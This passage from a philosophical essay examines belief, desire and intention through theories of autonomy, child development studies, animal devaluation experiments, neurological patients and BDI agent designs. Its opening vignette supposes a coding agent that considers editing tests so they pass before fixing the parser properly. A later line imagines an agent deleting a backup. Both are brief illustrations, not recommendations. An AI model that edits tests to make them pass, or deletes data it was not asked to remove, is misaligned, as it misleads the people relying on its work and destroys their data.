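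### Four verdicts on the coding agent

Suppose an engineer asks her coding agent to fix the date parser and goes to bed. Overnight, the agent works out that it could make the tests pass by editing them. It drops the idea, notes in its memory file that correct dates matter more than passing tests, and rewrites the parser. The agent is at or near the top of Feng's scale because no one was available to approve its actions. More demanding accounts of autonomy depend on other facts.

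If a coding system rewrites a parser as a step towards a goal supplied by an engineer, Luck and colleagues would classify it as an agent but not an autonomous one, because the goal is the engineer's. They would classify it as autonomous if its training had left it with a standing preference for tidy code and that preference also led it to tidy files nobody had mentioned, because the preference would be a motivation.

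For Frankfurt, the tidying would not settle whether the agent is a wanton, since a wanton can pursue any number of goals. The line in the memory file would interest him more because it is about which of two aims the agent should act on. If the line expresses something the agent wants, the agent has a second-order volition. But the log could look the same if the agent merely copied a common rule of good programming, in which case it may still be a wanton.

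Bratman's account fits the memory file best, because the line in it works like a policy about how to weigh one consideration against another. If the agent rereads the line and keeps to it for the rest of the night, its choices have some of the connections over time that Sartre's young man lost. If the agent rewrote the line whenever it became inconvenient, the line would never settle anything and so would not be a policy. An agent that tidies unasked but keeps to no policies is therefore autonomous for Luck and colleagues but not for Bratman. An agent that keeps to its policies but pursues only the goals people give it may be self-governing for Bratman, though Luck and colleagues would deny that it is autonomous.

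List wouldn't need the line. He would ask whether anyone could explain the night's work without mentioning what the agent was trying to do and what else it could have done. A record of billions of arithmetical operations would hardly help the engineer, so the agent probably has free will in his sense, and would have had it even if it had edited the tests. It also wouldn't matter to List that the agent started work only when she asked. He compares systems that wait for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time.

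Mele's case need not undermine every favourable verdict, even though developers gave the agent its leanings. The brainwashers bypassed values Beth already had, whereas before training there was no agent with values to bypass. A developer can therefore compare the first training to an upbringing. Retraining an agent that already had its own values would be harder to defend this way.

Each verdict also depends on a theory of desire or intention. A second-order volition is a desire, so it requires whatever desires require. If wanting something is being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about, the agent's edit to its memory file could express a second-order volition only if the agent has beliefs. If desire is instead a disposition to feel pleasure, the agent must also be capable of pleasure. An engineer who switched from the first theory to the second could therefore stop regarding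 her agent as self-governing without learning anything new about it.

Under the definition that Luck and colleagues use, a robot with a hunger level of 0.7 is autonomous once that number generates goals. To say that the robot therefore acts on its own desires is a further claim, which requires a theory on which a changing number can amount to wanting food. Reports that an agent worked for eight hours without help make no claim about what it believes, wants or intends.

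## How children and adults use the concepts

Lewis based his definitions on platitudes without asking people whether they accepted them. Psychologists have since tested how people use the concepts, starting with children too young to have learned all of them.

### Wanting before thinking

Wellman and Woolley (1990), in *From simple desires to ordinary beliefs*, told stories about cardboard characters to 16 children, most a few months short of their third birthday. In one story, Sam wants his rabbit, which may be in the shed or the garden. He looks in the garden and finds a dog. In another, Johnny wants his dog and finds it. The children had to predict whether each character would keep searching and, in a separate session, whether he would be happy or sad. Thirteen of the 16 got at least five out of six predictions right in each session. About seven times in ten, the children told apart pairs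 like Sam and Johnny, who both find a dog but want different animals. A child who thought that dogs make people happy, whatever they wanted, would have expected both characters to feel the same.

The next experiment compared desire with belief. Twenty children aged around three said whether they would rather play with puzzles in the classroom or sand in the playground, and then heard that Betsy wanted to do the other. In the matching belief stories, they guessed which of two places Sam's puppy was in, and then heard that Sam thought it was in the other. The children had to predict where Betsy and Sam would go. They were right in 93% of the desire stories and 73% of the belief stories. Nine children got every desire story right and at least one belief story wrong, while only one child did the reverse. Since guessing would have given 50%, some of the children must already have grasped belief.

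Wellman and Woolley explained how a child could predict what people do without thinking about their beliefs. Suppose Jill wants something that is in the kitchen. A child who knows that she wants it and where it is predicts that she will look in the kitchen, without considering whether Jill knows where it is. This method fails when somebody is mistaken, such as a man who searches the bedroom for a watch that is in the basement.

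In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu arranged tasks of this kind into a scale and tested it on 75 preschool children. Nearly all (95%) understood that two people can want different things. Fewer (84%) understood that two people can hold different opinions when the child doesn't know who is right. Fewer still understood that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is in it, and 59% understood that someone can believe something false. The fewest understood that people can hide what they feel.

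Children in some countries learn part of this sequence in a different order. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 in the United States and Australia, and found a common sequence with some cultural differences. Chinese children tend to understand that someone can be ignorant of a fact before they understand that people can hold different opinions, the reverse of the order in the other two countries. *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development* found the same reversal in Iran, and connected it with an emphasis on acquiring knowledge, respecting parents and avoiding disputes. The reversal involves only the steps about belief and knowledge, so it doesn't affect the finding that children understand differing desires first.

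Larger differences appear in the Pacific. *Understanding others' preferences* cites studies in which children in Samoa didn't ascribe false beliefs until adolescence, although other research there has found otherwise. Some researchers say that people in these societies consider it inappropriate to speculate about what others think or feel, which may partly explain the children's answers.

### Whether the child has the same concept of desire

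These results refute the claim that the concepts depend on each other only if two-year-olds who understand wanting but not believing have the adult concept of desire. Wellman and Woolley didn't think they do. In their view, a young child thinks of wanting an apple as a kind of longing directed at the apple itself, whereas adults think of a person as wanting a certain state of affairs, which the person has to represent somehow. They added that in adult thinking, wanting an apple implies believing that apples exist. That can't be true of every desire, since people want cures that they know nobody has discovered, but adults do normally expect desires to come with some beliefs.

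On this view, children start with a simple theory of other people and replace it when it fails. A child who thinks only about wants cannot explain why two characters who want the same thing look for it in different places. A holist can therefore accept all the results and say that children acquire the interdependent concept of desire later, along with the concept of belief.

Josef Perner and his colleagues went further and suggested that young children don't understand wants as states of mind. A child may think it is good for his mother to eat broccoli and good for him to eat crackers, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas and bad for people. He could then predict what everyone will eat without considering anyone's point of view. Steglich-Petersen and Michael, in *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning*, describe an experiment that seemed to support this. Three-year-olds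 played a puzzle game against a puppet called Fat Cat, and whenever one player needed a red card, the other needed a blue one. When asked which colour Fat Cat wanted, the children often named the colour they wanted themselves.

The game was complicated, though, because the children had to work out from the puppet's half-finished puzzle which piece he needed. Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues simplified it by letting the other player announce which sticker he wanted. In another of their stories, two characters in the same boat quarrelled about which way to steer. Three-year-olds then did much better at saying what each character wanted than on tests of false belief.

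In *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022) chose desires that Perner's theory can't easily explain. If somebody wants to hurt another child for no reason, the result isn't good in any sense, so anyone who understands this desire has to see it from the wicked person's point of view. Young children reported wicked desires as well as harmless ones, and did better with both than with false beliefs. The comparison with beliefs isn't perfectly even, because the children only had to repeat what someone wanted, while they had to work out the answer in the belief test. But it is hard to see how a child who thought only about what is good for people could have understood the wicked desires.

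The same study found that children who did well on desire tests were no more likely than others to do well on belief tests. Results on different belief tests, however, do correlate with one another. *Developmental Unity of False Belief Understanding Across Cultures* tested children in Leipzig and children from two southern African peoples, the Khwe and the Haiǁom. In all three groups, children who understood that someone can be wrong about where a thing is also tended to understand that someone can know a thing under one description and not another. We would expect this pattern if children learn belief and desire as separate concepts, although a desire test that nearly every child passes can't correlate strongly with anything.

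Some psychologists doubt that the concept of belief develops later. In an experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, 15-month-olds looked longer, as if surprised, when a woman searched for an object in the right place even though she should have had a false belief about where it was. Steglich-Petersen and Michael reply that the infants may only have kept track of where she last saw the object, which doesn't require the idea that she represents the world in some way. In an earlier study of older children, 90% looked first at the place where a mistaken person would search, but only 45% gave that place when asked.

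Even if children understand desire first, the order in which they learn the concepts is weak evidence about whether one depends on another. Children usually learn to walk before they learn to read, and neither skill is part of the other. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* notes that researchers generally accept the sequence of steps but aren't sure whether each step is necessary for the next.

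How young children make their predictions is more informative. The child who expects Jill to look in the kitchen still needs to know both that she wants the object and that it is in the kitchen. He uses the object's actual location where an adult would use Jill's belief about it. So Davidson was right that a desire explains little by itself, but a fact can complete the explanation in place of another attitude. Similarly, Schünemann and colleagues observe that when someone asks why a woman opened the window, adults usually answer that she wanted more air, without adding that she believed opening it would let air in.

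The concept of belief is harder to use on its own than the concept of desire. If a child learns only that Jill thinks the object is in the kitchen, he can't predict what she will do until he knows whether she wants it. Steglich-Petersen and Michael argue that desire comes first because people can do most of what they do with the two concepts using desire alone, and much less using belief alone. This asymmetry doesn't help an engineer who wants to say that her agent thinks something without saying that it wants anything. But the asymmetry is about how useful the concepts are for predicting behaviour, and a concept can apply to something even when applying it predicts nothing.

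Children seem to understand intention later than belief or desire. Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chef who serves a dinner decorated with nuts, impresses his guests and causes an allergic reaction in one of them. He served the nuts and impressed his guests intentionally, but he caused the reaction by accident. Telling these apart requires knowing what he wanted and what he knew about the guest. Earlier studies found that children learn to do this relatively late, although Blomberg and colleagues set out to check whether difficult questions had hidden an earlier ability.

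### What adults need before they say "he tried"

In 1997, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked adults to rate 20 actions from "not at all" to "completely" intentional (described in Malle and Nelson, *Judging Mens Rea*, 2003). About half of them first read a definition of "intentional". Agreement was equally high with and without the definition, so people seem to already share a concept of intentional action. Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues repeated the study twice, with 46 and then 817 people, and their results support the same conclusion (*Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, 2022).

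Malle and Knobe asked 159 students what "intentionally" means. Of those who offered more than synonyms, 51% mentioned an intention or decision, 39% a belief, 27% a desire and 23% awareness of what one is doing. Nobody mentioned all four. Even if people do treat these concepts as connected, most can't list them all when asked to define the word.

Their judgements of particular cases fit together much better. In one story, David and his friends toss a coin to decide whether to go to a film, and the coin lands on tails. Malle and Knobe varied whether David wanted to see the film, whether he had heard that tails meant going, and whether he had learned to make coins land as he liked. When David had both the desire and the belief, 81% of participants said that he tried to get tails. With the desire alone the figure was 21%, and with the belief alone 31%. Few participants thought that trying was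 enough to make the result intentional. When David had the desire, the belief and the skill, 76% said that he got tails intentionally, but only 3% said so when he lacked the skill.

These answers closely match Lewis's platitude about desire, belief and intention, but they don't show that the link is constitutive. If David never heard what tails stood for, he had no reason to prefer it, so a participant who thought of beliefs and desires only as evidence of intention would also doubt that he tried. David also lacked only a very specific belief, and presumably still knew what a coin was. To test whether people think intention *requires* belief, an experimenter would have to describe someone who definitely intends something but has no relevant beliefs, and ask whether the description makes sense.

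Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, gives an everyday example of how people check one attitude against others. Ben asks Anne why she went to the kitchen, and she says she wanted to get water for his plants. If he doesn't believe her, he may ask since when she has cared about his plants, or point out that they aren't dry. Ben tests a claim about one desire against other things he knows about Anne, which is roughly what Davidson's interpreter does.

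### The chairman who didn't care

However, moral judgements also affect whether people call an action intentional. In an experiment Knobe published in 2003, people in a New York park read about the chairman of a company who learns that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. 82% of those who read this version said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77% of them said he did *not* help it intentionally.

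The chairman wants the same thing and knows just as much in both versions. In *Intentional action in folk psychology*, Knobe (2003) reported four other experiments, ruled out several alternative explanations, and concluded that ideas of good and bad are part of how people understand intentional action.

The result seems to contradict the coin study, since the chairman had no desire to harm anything. Knobe and Burra, in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, suggest that people judge whether someone had an *intention* by what they think was in his mind, but also consider whether the act was good or bad when judging whether he acted *intentionally*. So the word "intentionally" is a poor guide to which other attitudes a speaker attributes. An engineer who complains that her coding agent deleted a backup intentionally may mean only that it had the information and that the result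 was bad, not that it wanted the backup gone. The chairman's case doesn't support the idea that people would drop the requirement of belief too, because he knew what would happen.

The difference matters in court, where a person's guilt may depend on his state of mind. Malle and Nelson report that some legal writers count every foreseen consequence as intended, while others sharply distinguish knowing from intending. They recommend that the law use "intention" as ordinary people do, since jurors who already have a concept will find it hard to apply a slightly different one under the same name. This is a good argument about juries, but it doesn't show that ordinary people correctly describe what happens in a defendant's mind.

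Malle and Knobe (2001) said they were studying how people use the concepts of desire and intention, and set aside what those states ultimately are. How much usage matters depends on one's theory of mind. On Lewis's view, everyday platitudes fix what the word "belief" stands for, so if a survey found that most people reject a platitude, that would be a reason to take it off the list. A representationalist has less reason to worry about surveys, because people can use a word in the same way for centuries and be wrong about the thing. Chemists, for example, once agreed well enough about how to use "phlogiston", though there is no such substance. On either view, a survey can't show whether a particular machine has beliefs.

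### Companies, robots and chatbots

People will describe almost anything in mental terms if it moves in the right way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which triangles and a circle move around. Viewers saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Their agreement is evidence of how people interpret movement, but not that the shapes have minds.

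In a 2007 study, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on 18 mental capacities. The answers in 2,399 completed surveys varied along two main dimensions. The researchers called one "experience", which included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and the other "agency", which included self-control, memory, planning and thought. People rated God high on agency and low on experience. They also rated the robot low on experience, but somewhat higher on agency.

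In the survey, desire fell under experience, together with hunger and pain, while thought and planning fell under agency. This split separates concepts that Lewis defined together. It suggests that many people would more readily say that a robot thinks and plans than that it wants anything, which is what the atomist hopes to be able to say. But respondents compared characters' capacities and were never asked whether something could plan without having desires.

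Studies of companies suggest the opposite. Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people how natural various sentences about a corporation sounded. People found it natural to say that a company believes its profits will rise, wants to change its image or intends to release a product, but strange to say that it was experiencing great joy or feeling excruciating pain. They treated wanting like believing and intending, and treated only feelings differently.

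One explanation is that "want" has two uses. People may take it to mean longing when it appears in a list with fear and hunger, and having a goal when it appears in a sentence about business strategy. Philosophers disagree in a similar way, with some defining desire by pleasure and others by action. If this explanation is right, ordinary speakers would accept that a company wants a new image in one sense and deny it in the other, so neither study can settle whether people think belief requires desire. "The company believes" may also be only a short way of talking about its managers.

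Research on machines has usually grouped these concepts or asked about something else. Nicolas Spatola and his colleagues showed people examples of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible various descriptions were. They distinguished between ascribing cognition, emotion and a spirit to a robot. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more ready to ascribe cognition to robots but not emotion, while Western participants with such beliefs were more ready to ascribe emotion but not cognition. So people don't draw the line between thinking and feeling in the same way everywhere, and belief and desire could easily fall on different sides of it in different places.

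Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans in 2024, most of whom granted at least some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experience. People who attributed more consciousness to it also tended to attribute to it more of the mental states that go with feeling. Those who used such systems more often were more willing to make these attributions, perhaps because they had learned something about the systems, or because fluent conversation had weakened their doubts. Users of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, had already credited it with understanding that it didn't have. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who give ordinary judgements about chatbots considerable weight, reply that the impression of understanding soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern language model.

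Researchers could test the atomist's claim more directly with a questionnaire that describes a program that keeps accurate records of the weather and has no goals. They could ask respondents whether the program believes that it is raining. Separate questions should cover whether it could want something in the sense of aiming at it, and whether it could want something in the sense of longing for it. A respondent who says yes to the belief and no to both kinds of wanting would be using the words as the atomist does.

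## Tests for belief and desire in animals and patients

Rats can't report what they believe or want, so psychologists change a rat's situation and see whether its behaviour changes. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out rules for doing this in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). In their view, an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire only if it results from a belief that the action causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. A rat's pressing of a lever for food shows belief if the rat presses less once pressing no longer causes food to arrive, and it shows desire if the rat presses less once the food has lost its value.

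In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson defended this approach against Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff. They pointed out that people are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light in mental terms. They argued that nobody should take such explanations literally until someone can specify the conditions under which they would be wrong.

### Does the animal know what its action does?

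To test for belief, an experimenter changes how much difference the action makes. Psychologists usually measure this as

ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

where O is the outcome and A is the action. Suppose a press brings a pellet one time in five and pellets never come otherwise, so that ΔP is 0.2. If the experimenter then delivers pellets just as often when the rat isn't pressing, ΔP falls to zero and the rat gains nothing by pressing. In the typical result, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, the animal becomes less likely to press.

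Some animals do badly when their action prevents the outcome. Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away when they ran towards it, and they kept chasing it. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still have believed that approaching worked, since they got the food about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal for food. When pecking cancelled the food, the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Getting food without pecking should have weakened any belief that pecking produced food, but it started the pecking again. The bird was probably reacting to the signal, not trying to get food by pecking.

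### The pellets that made rats ill

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments that test for desire. Both had the same four steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind of food whatever they did, on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the other.
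2. The experimenters gave half the design, the experimental group, an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing. They gave the control group an aversion to the free food.
3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer brought any food. The experimental group pressed less than the control group.
4. The experimenters then let the rats earn food again, and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

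The aversion came from lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the rats came to eat less of the food over several pairings with the illness.

An older theory could explain a less careful version of this experiment. Edward Thorndike held that a reward only strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so the animal learns nothing about what the response is for. If pressing had brought nasty pellets during the test, the rats could have learned on the spot to press less, as Thorndike would expect. Because no food came, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brought these pellets and that these pellets were bad. The control group ruled out the possibility that illness alone had put the rats off pressing.

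In a later experiment, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained each rat to perform two actions for two different rewards. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, explains that a rat might press a lever for sugar solution and pull a chain for food pellets. After one of the rewards had made the rats ill, they cut back on the action that used to earn it but not on the other. A general loss of appetite doesn't explain this result, because it would have affected both actions.

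Rats with more practice can fail the test. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes a 1980 experiment in which Adams gave rats one session where every press earned a pellet and four half-hour sessions where pellets became available about once a minute. The rats then acquired an aversion to the pellets, but in the test without food they pressed as often as rats with no aversion. They slowed down only when pressing brought pellets again. Two years later Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards with rats that had earned 500, and only the rats with less practice passed. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that researchers have repeated this finding many times in animals and people, though some attempts with people have failed.

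The practised rats had lost their desire for the pellets, but they pressed out of habit. People also act out of habit. Nelson quotes a man who meant to get his car out but stopped in the porch to put on his boots and gardening jacket. Failing the test therefore shows that a particular action doesn't depend on the animal's current desires, but not that the animal has none. Nelson's experiments support this, because well-practised rats became sensitive to the food's value again when he changed how often or how much he rewarded them.

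### Testing one attitude by assuming the other

An experimenter can change what the lever does and spoil the food independently of each other, so the two criteria can be applied separately. But each criterion works only if the animal also has the other attitude. A rat that did not believe the lever brought pellets would press just as much after the pellets had made it ill. If a rat had never wanted pellets, it would have no reason to press even when the lever worked. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, treats this dependence as a general feature of explaining what animals do.

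The tests can also give different results for the same animal. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given the drug MK-801 still pressed less when the food lost its value, but seemed less sensitive to changes in what pressing achieved. This could be desire without belief, but the rats may not have been pressing in order to get anything, because animals also approach things they merely associate with food, and do so less when the food loses its value. Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, deal with such cases by requiring that the change in the food's value affect the action *through* the link between action and outcome, so their version of the belief criterion refers to the result of the desire test.

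The desire test also assumes that the rat has learned that the reward's value has changed. Heyes and Dickinson warned that an experimenter might make a hungry rat thirsty, see no change in how hard it works for sugar solution and wrongly conclude that it isn't acting on a desire. But rats adjust their effort only if they have already tried the rewards while thirsty. *Animal emotion* describes a similar experiment in which rats that weren't hungry learned to press for a new food. Hunger made them press more only if they had eaten that food while hungry before.

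Balleine and colleagues found that when a reward loses its value, the effect on a rat's action depends on how close that action is to the reward. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Straight afterwards, eight of them received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, when they were much less likely to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected straight away performed the final action less often than the other rats, but not the earlier action. In a second experiment, rats that became ill also performed the earlier action less often, but only if they had tasted the sugar again. A rat therefore seems to need something like a belief about how good a food is before the food's value affects the earlier steps in getting it.

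Knowledge seems to depend less on desire. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze of 15 junctions without food for ten trials, then put food at the end on the eleventh. On the twelfth, these rats made as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start, or fewer. They had apparently learned the route before there was anything they wanted at the end. The rats surely wanted other things, such as a way out, so the experiment doesn't separate belief from all desire. But until the food appeared, their choices revealed little about what they knew, just as Carla's refusal to carry an umbrella revealed little about her opinion of the weather.

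### The dog at the wrong tree

Davidson denied that animals have beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he discussed an example from Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks at the oak. Malcolm found it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson asked exactly what the dog was supposed to think. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Nothing it does seems to settle the question. Davidson added that to think of something as a tree, the dog would need many other beliefs, for example that trees grow and that they burn. But he relied mainly on another argument, which Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs as follows:

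1. Anything with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything with the concept of belief has language.
4. So anything with propositional attitudes has language.

Davidson used surprise to explain what having the concept of belief involves. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised, because he realises that his belief was false. Davidson thought that only a creature capable of this kind of surprise could have beliefs.

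Roskies replies that no single meaning of "concept of belief" makes both the second and the third premise true. If having the concept means understanding that people can have false beliefs, many psychologists think children lack it until about four. But two-year-olds can already say what they think and want, so the second premise would be false. If the concept only requires grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, infants seem to have it before they can talk. Karen Wynn put two toys behind a screen while five-month-olds watched. When she lowered the screen, they looked longer if only one toy was there. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations.

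Looking longer is weaker evidence than Roskies suggests. Davidson thought of surprise as realising that one had been wrong, and an infant's brain could register a mismatch without the infant realising this. But Davidson then needs to explain why nothing can have a belief without this more demanding kind of surprise. Hans-Johann Glock argued in *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts* (2000) that an animal can notice and correct a mistake without having the concept of a mistake. He thought that animals can have simple thoughts, of the kind that they can express in behaviour. For example, a dog can show that it thinks the cat is in the tree, but not that it thinks the cat will be back on Wednesday.

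Glock's view also answers much of the argument about trees. Marrone (2020), in *Belief, Animals, Robots*, points out that if a dog is chasing a cat that disappears near a tree in a flower bed, the dog will bark at the tree and not the flowers, so it must distinguish things cats can climb from things they can't. It doesn't need to know that trees burn. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, accepts that having a reason requires some holism and the possibility of mistakes, but argues that animals can meet these requirements on "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons but can't apply them to everything else. On this view a dog's beliefs belong to a small pattern that still includes a desire to catch the cat. Rejecting Davidson's claim about language therefore doesn't separate belief from desire.

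### Patients who know but don't act

Human patients offer a better chance of finding belief without desire, because they can say what they know. In the 1980s the neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described three people with damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, deep structures that help to start actions. Their intelligence was normal and they had little or no difficulty moving, but when left alone they did almost nothing. When somebody prompted them, they could act and think much as before. Neurologists now call this condition auto-activation deficit. Patients often report that their minds are empty when nobody is talking to them, and this doesn't seem to bother them.

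In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and her colleagues asked such patients to squeeze a handgrip. The patients could squeeze harder when asked, but didn't do so for the chance to win more money. Their skin responses suggested that larger sums still affected them emotionally. Rewards seem to have had much less influence on what the patients did, but the patients may have kept some sense of what the rewards were worth.

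*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* makes a similar distinction. A person can fail to act because he doesn't know what an action causes, because he doesn't value the outcome, or because he can't combine what he knows with what he values. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals*, people with psychosis learned which way to tilt a vending machine to get each of two items, and had to answer six questions in a row correctly to show that they had learned it. The experimenters then told them that one item was now worth fewer credits, but some participants showed no clear preference for the action that produced the other item. These participants knew what each action did and had been told what each item was worth, so they may have had difficulty combining the two.

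Knowledge can fail to guide behaviour even when a patient can state it. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* used the measure ΔP to compare how much difference a person's action made, how much difference the person thought it made, and how often the person acted. The patients' behaviour did not match their knowledge of what their actions did. A rat that behaved this way would fail the belief test, and researchers could not ask it what it knew.

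### Wanting and liking

Whether a patient has lost his desires also depends on what "desire" means. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* notes that people who have eaten their fill of a food rate its pleasantness as zero and stop trying to get more. Pleasure and motivation therefore usually change together, but Kent Berridge and his colleagues showed that one can change without the other. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating of their own accord, but when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, they made the same licking movements as healthy rats. Berridge concluded that they still liked sugar but no longer "wanted" it. He puts "wanted" in quotation marks because he means a pull towards rewards that doesn't require a conscious goal.

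This pull can change without the experience that lever pressing seems to require. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts Dickinson and Balleine's results with an experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge. Well-nourished rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they avoided the lever. The experimenters then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it. They relied on what they had learned about the lever, but they had never tasted salt when they needed it, so they had no experience of it as good. "Wanting" therefore depends less on belief than do the desires that Dickinson studied.

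Theories of desire differ on whether the rats without dopamine still desired sugar. If a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, they did, but if it is a disposition to do what they believe will get them sugar, they had lost most of that desire. The theories differ in the same way on a patient who enjoys a meal when someone serves it but would never go looking for one.

### Can belief outlast desire?

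A man with auto-activation deficit who can name the prime minister but does nothing unprompted resembles the altered Mrs T, who keeps her memory but stops caring about anything. He still isn't a clear counterexample to attitude holism. He answers questions, which suggests some willingness to do what others want, and he may enjoy his food. That may be all the desire that attitude holism requires.

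Suppose another patient actually has no desires and answers questions by reflex. He seems to believe what he says, so a holist might propose that a believer must have had desires at some time, as a widow must have been married. Lewis's account also allows for a believer who has lost every desire.

Now suppose that he learns his new doctor's name. This belief has never worked with any desire of his, yet it seems no different from a nurse's belief about the same name. His past desires may help explain how he became able to learn names, but they don't seem to be part of what he now believes. A holist can reply that his memory developed to guide action, and that only such a history makes its contents beliefs. This reply keeps a constitutive link between belief and desire, but it allows the desire to be a past one, so it doesn't imply that anyone who believes something wants something now.

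Patients who fell ill as adults can't provide a test of the historical version, because they all once had ordinary desires. A test would require someone who had never wanted anything, a real counterpart of a Weather Watcher without hopes. A baby who wanted nothing would hardly explore or learn to talk, so it might never acquire many beliefs. But this would show only that people need desires to *develop* beliefs, just as they need food, and not that desire is part of what belief is.

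## Machines built with separate beliefs, desires and intentions

An engineer can give a program separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, then empty one and see what still works. Doctors can't run a similar test on a person, because they can't remove one attitude and leave the others intact. Designs with these separate stores, called BDI architectures, date from the 1980s and grew out of Bratman's theory of intention.

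### Why intention might need its own store

If an intention were only a strong desire combined with some beliefs, a machine would need only two stores. Bratman treated intention as a separate attitude because of what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes his 1987 description of intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", which people tend to keep without reconsidering and use in further reasoning. For example, a woman who intends to cook pasta on Saturday works out when to buy the ingredients, while even a strong desire to cook pasta needn't lead her to do so.

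Unlike desires, intentions must be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, explained that people make plans to coordinate what they do, and a plan they believe is impossible can't help them do that.

Bratman then imagined playing two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he guides a missile towards a target, and the games are so difficult that he doubts he will hit either target. He knows that the games are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. There is a reward for hitting either one, so he sensibly tries for both.

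Suppose he hits the first target through skill. He seems to have hit it intentionally. If this required an intention to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second target, because he was trying just as hard to hit that one. He knew he couldn't hit both, so having both intentions would have been irrational, but his strategy was reasonable. Bratman concluded that he intended to hit neither target, though he wanted to hit each and may have intended to *try* to hit each.

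Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's theory has too many states that resemble intentions. A critic can say instead that the player does intend to hit each target, and that intentions need not be consistent when there is a good reason for them not to be. This view makes intention more like desire, but it doesn't explain why people stick to their intentions or look for ways to carry them out.

The demand for consistency links intention to belief in an unusual way. Bratman allowed that someone might intend to stop at a bookshop while believing that he won't. He would be irrational, but he would still have the intention. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he considers demands like this part of what plans are. So an intention must be subject to the demand, even if the person who has it violates the demand. A creature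 with no beliefs could never violate it, but it also couldn't work out how to carry out a plan.

Some philosophers still think that beliefs and desires are enough, without a separate store of intentions. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) argues that a human intention is a desire that meets two conditions. The person must believe that some behaviour would make the desired thing more likely in a situation she expects to arise. She must also be ready to start behaving that way, without further reasoning, once she thinks the situation has arisen. On this account, a basketball player who shoots from behind the halfway line as time runs out intends to score, though he knows he will probably miss. Sinhababu offers this only as an account of human minds, and he accepts that engineers could follow Bratman and build artificial intelligences whose intentions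 are not made of beliefs and desires.

### Is intending a kind of believing?

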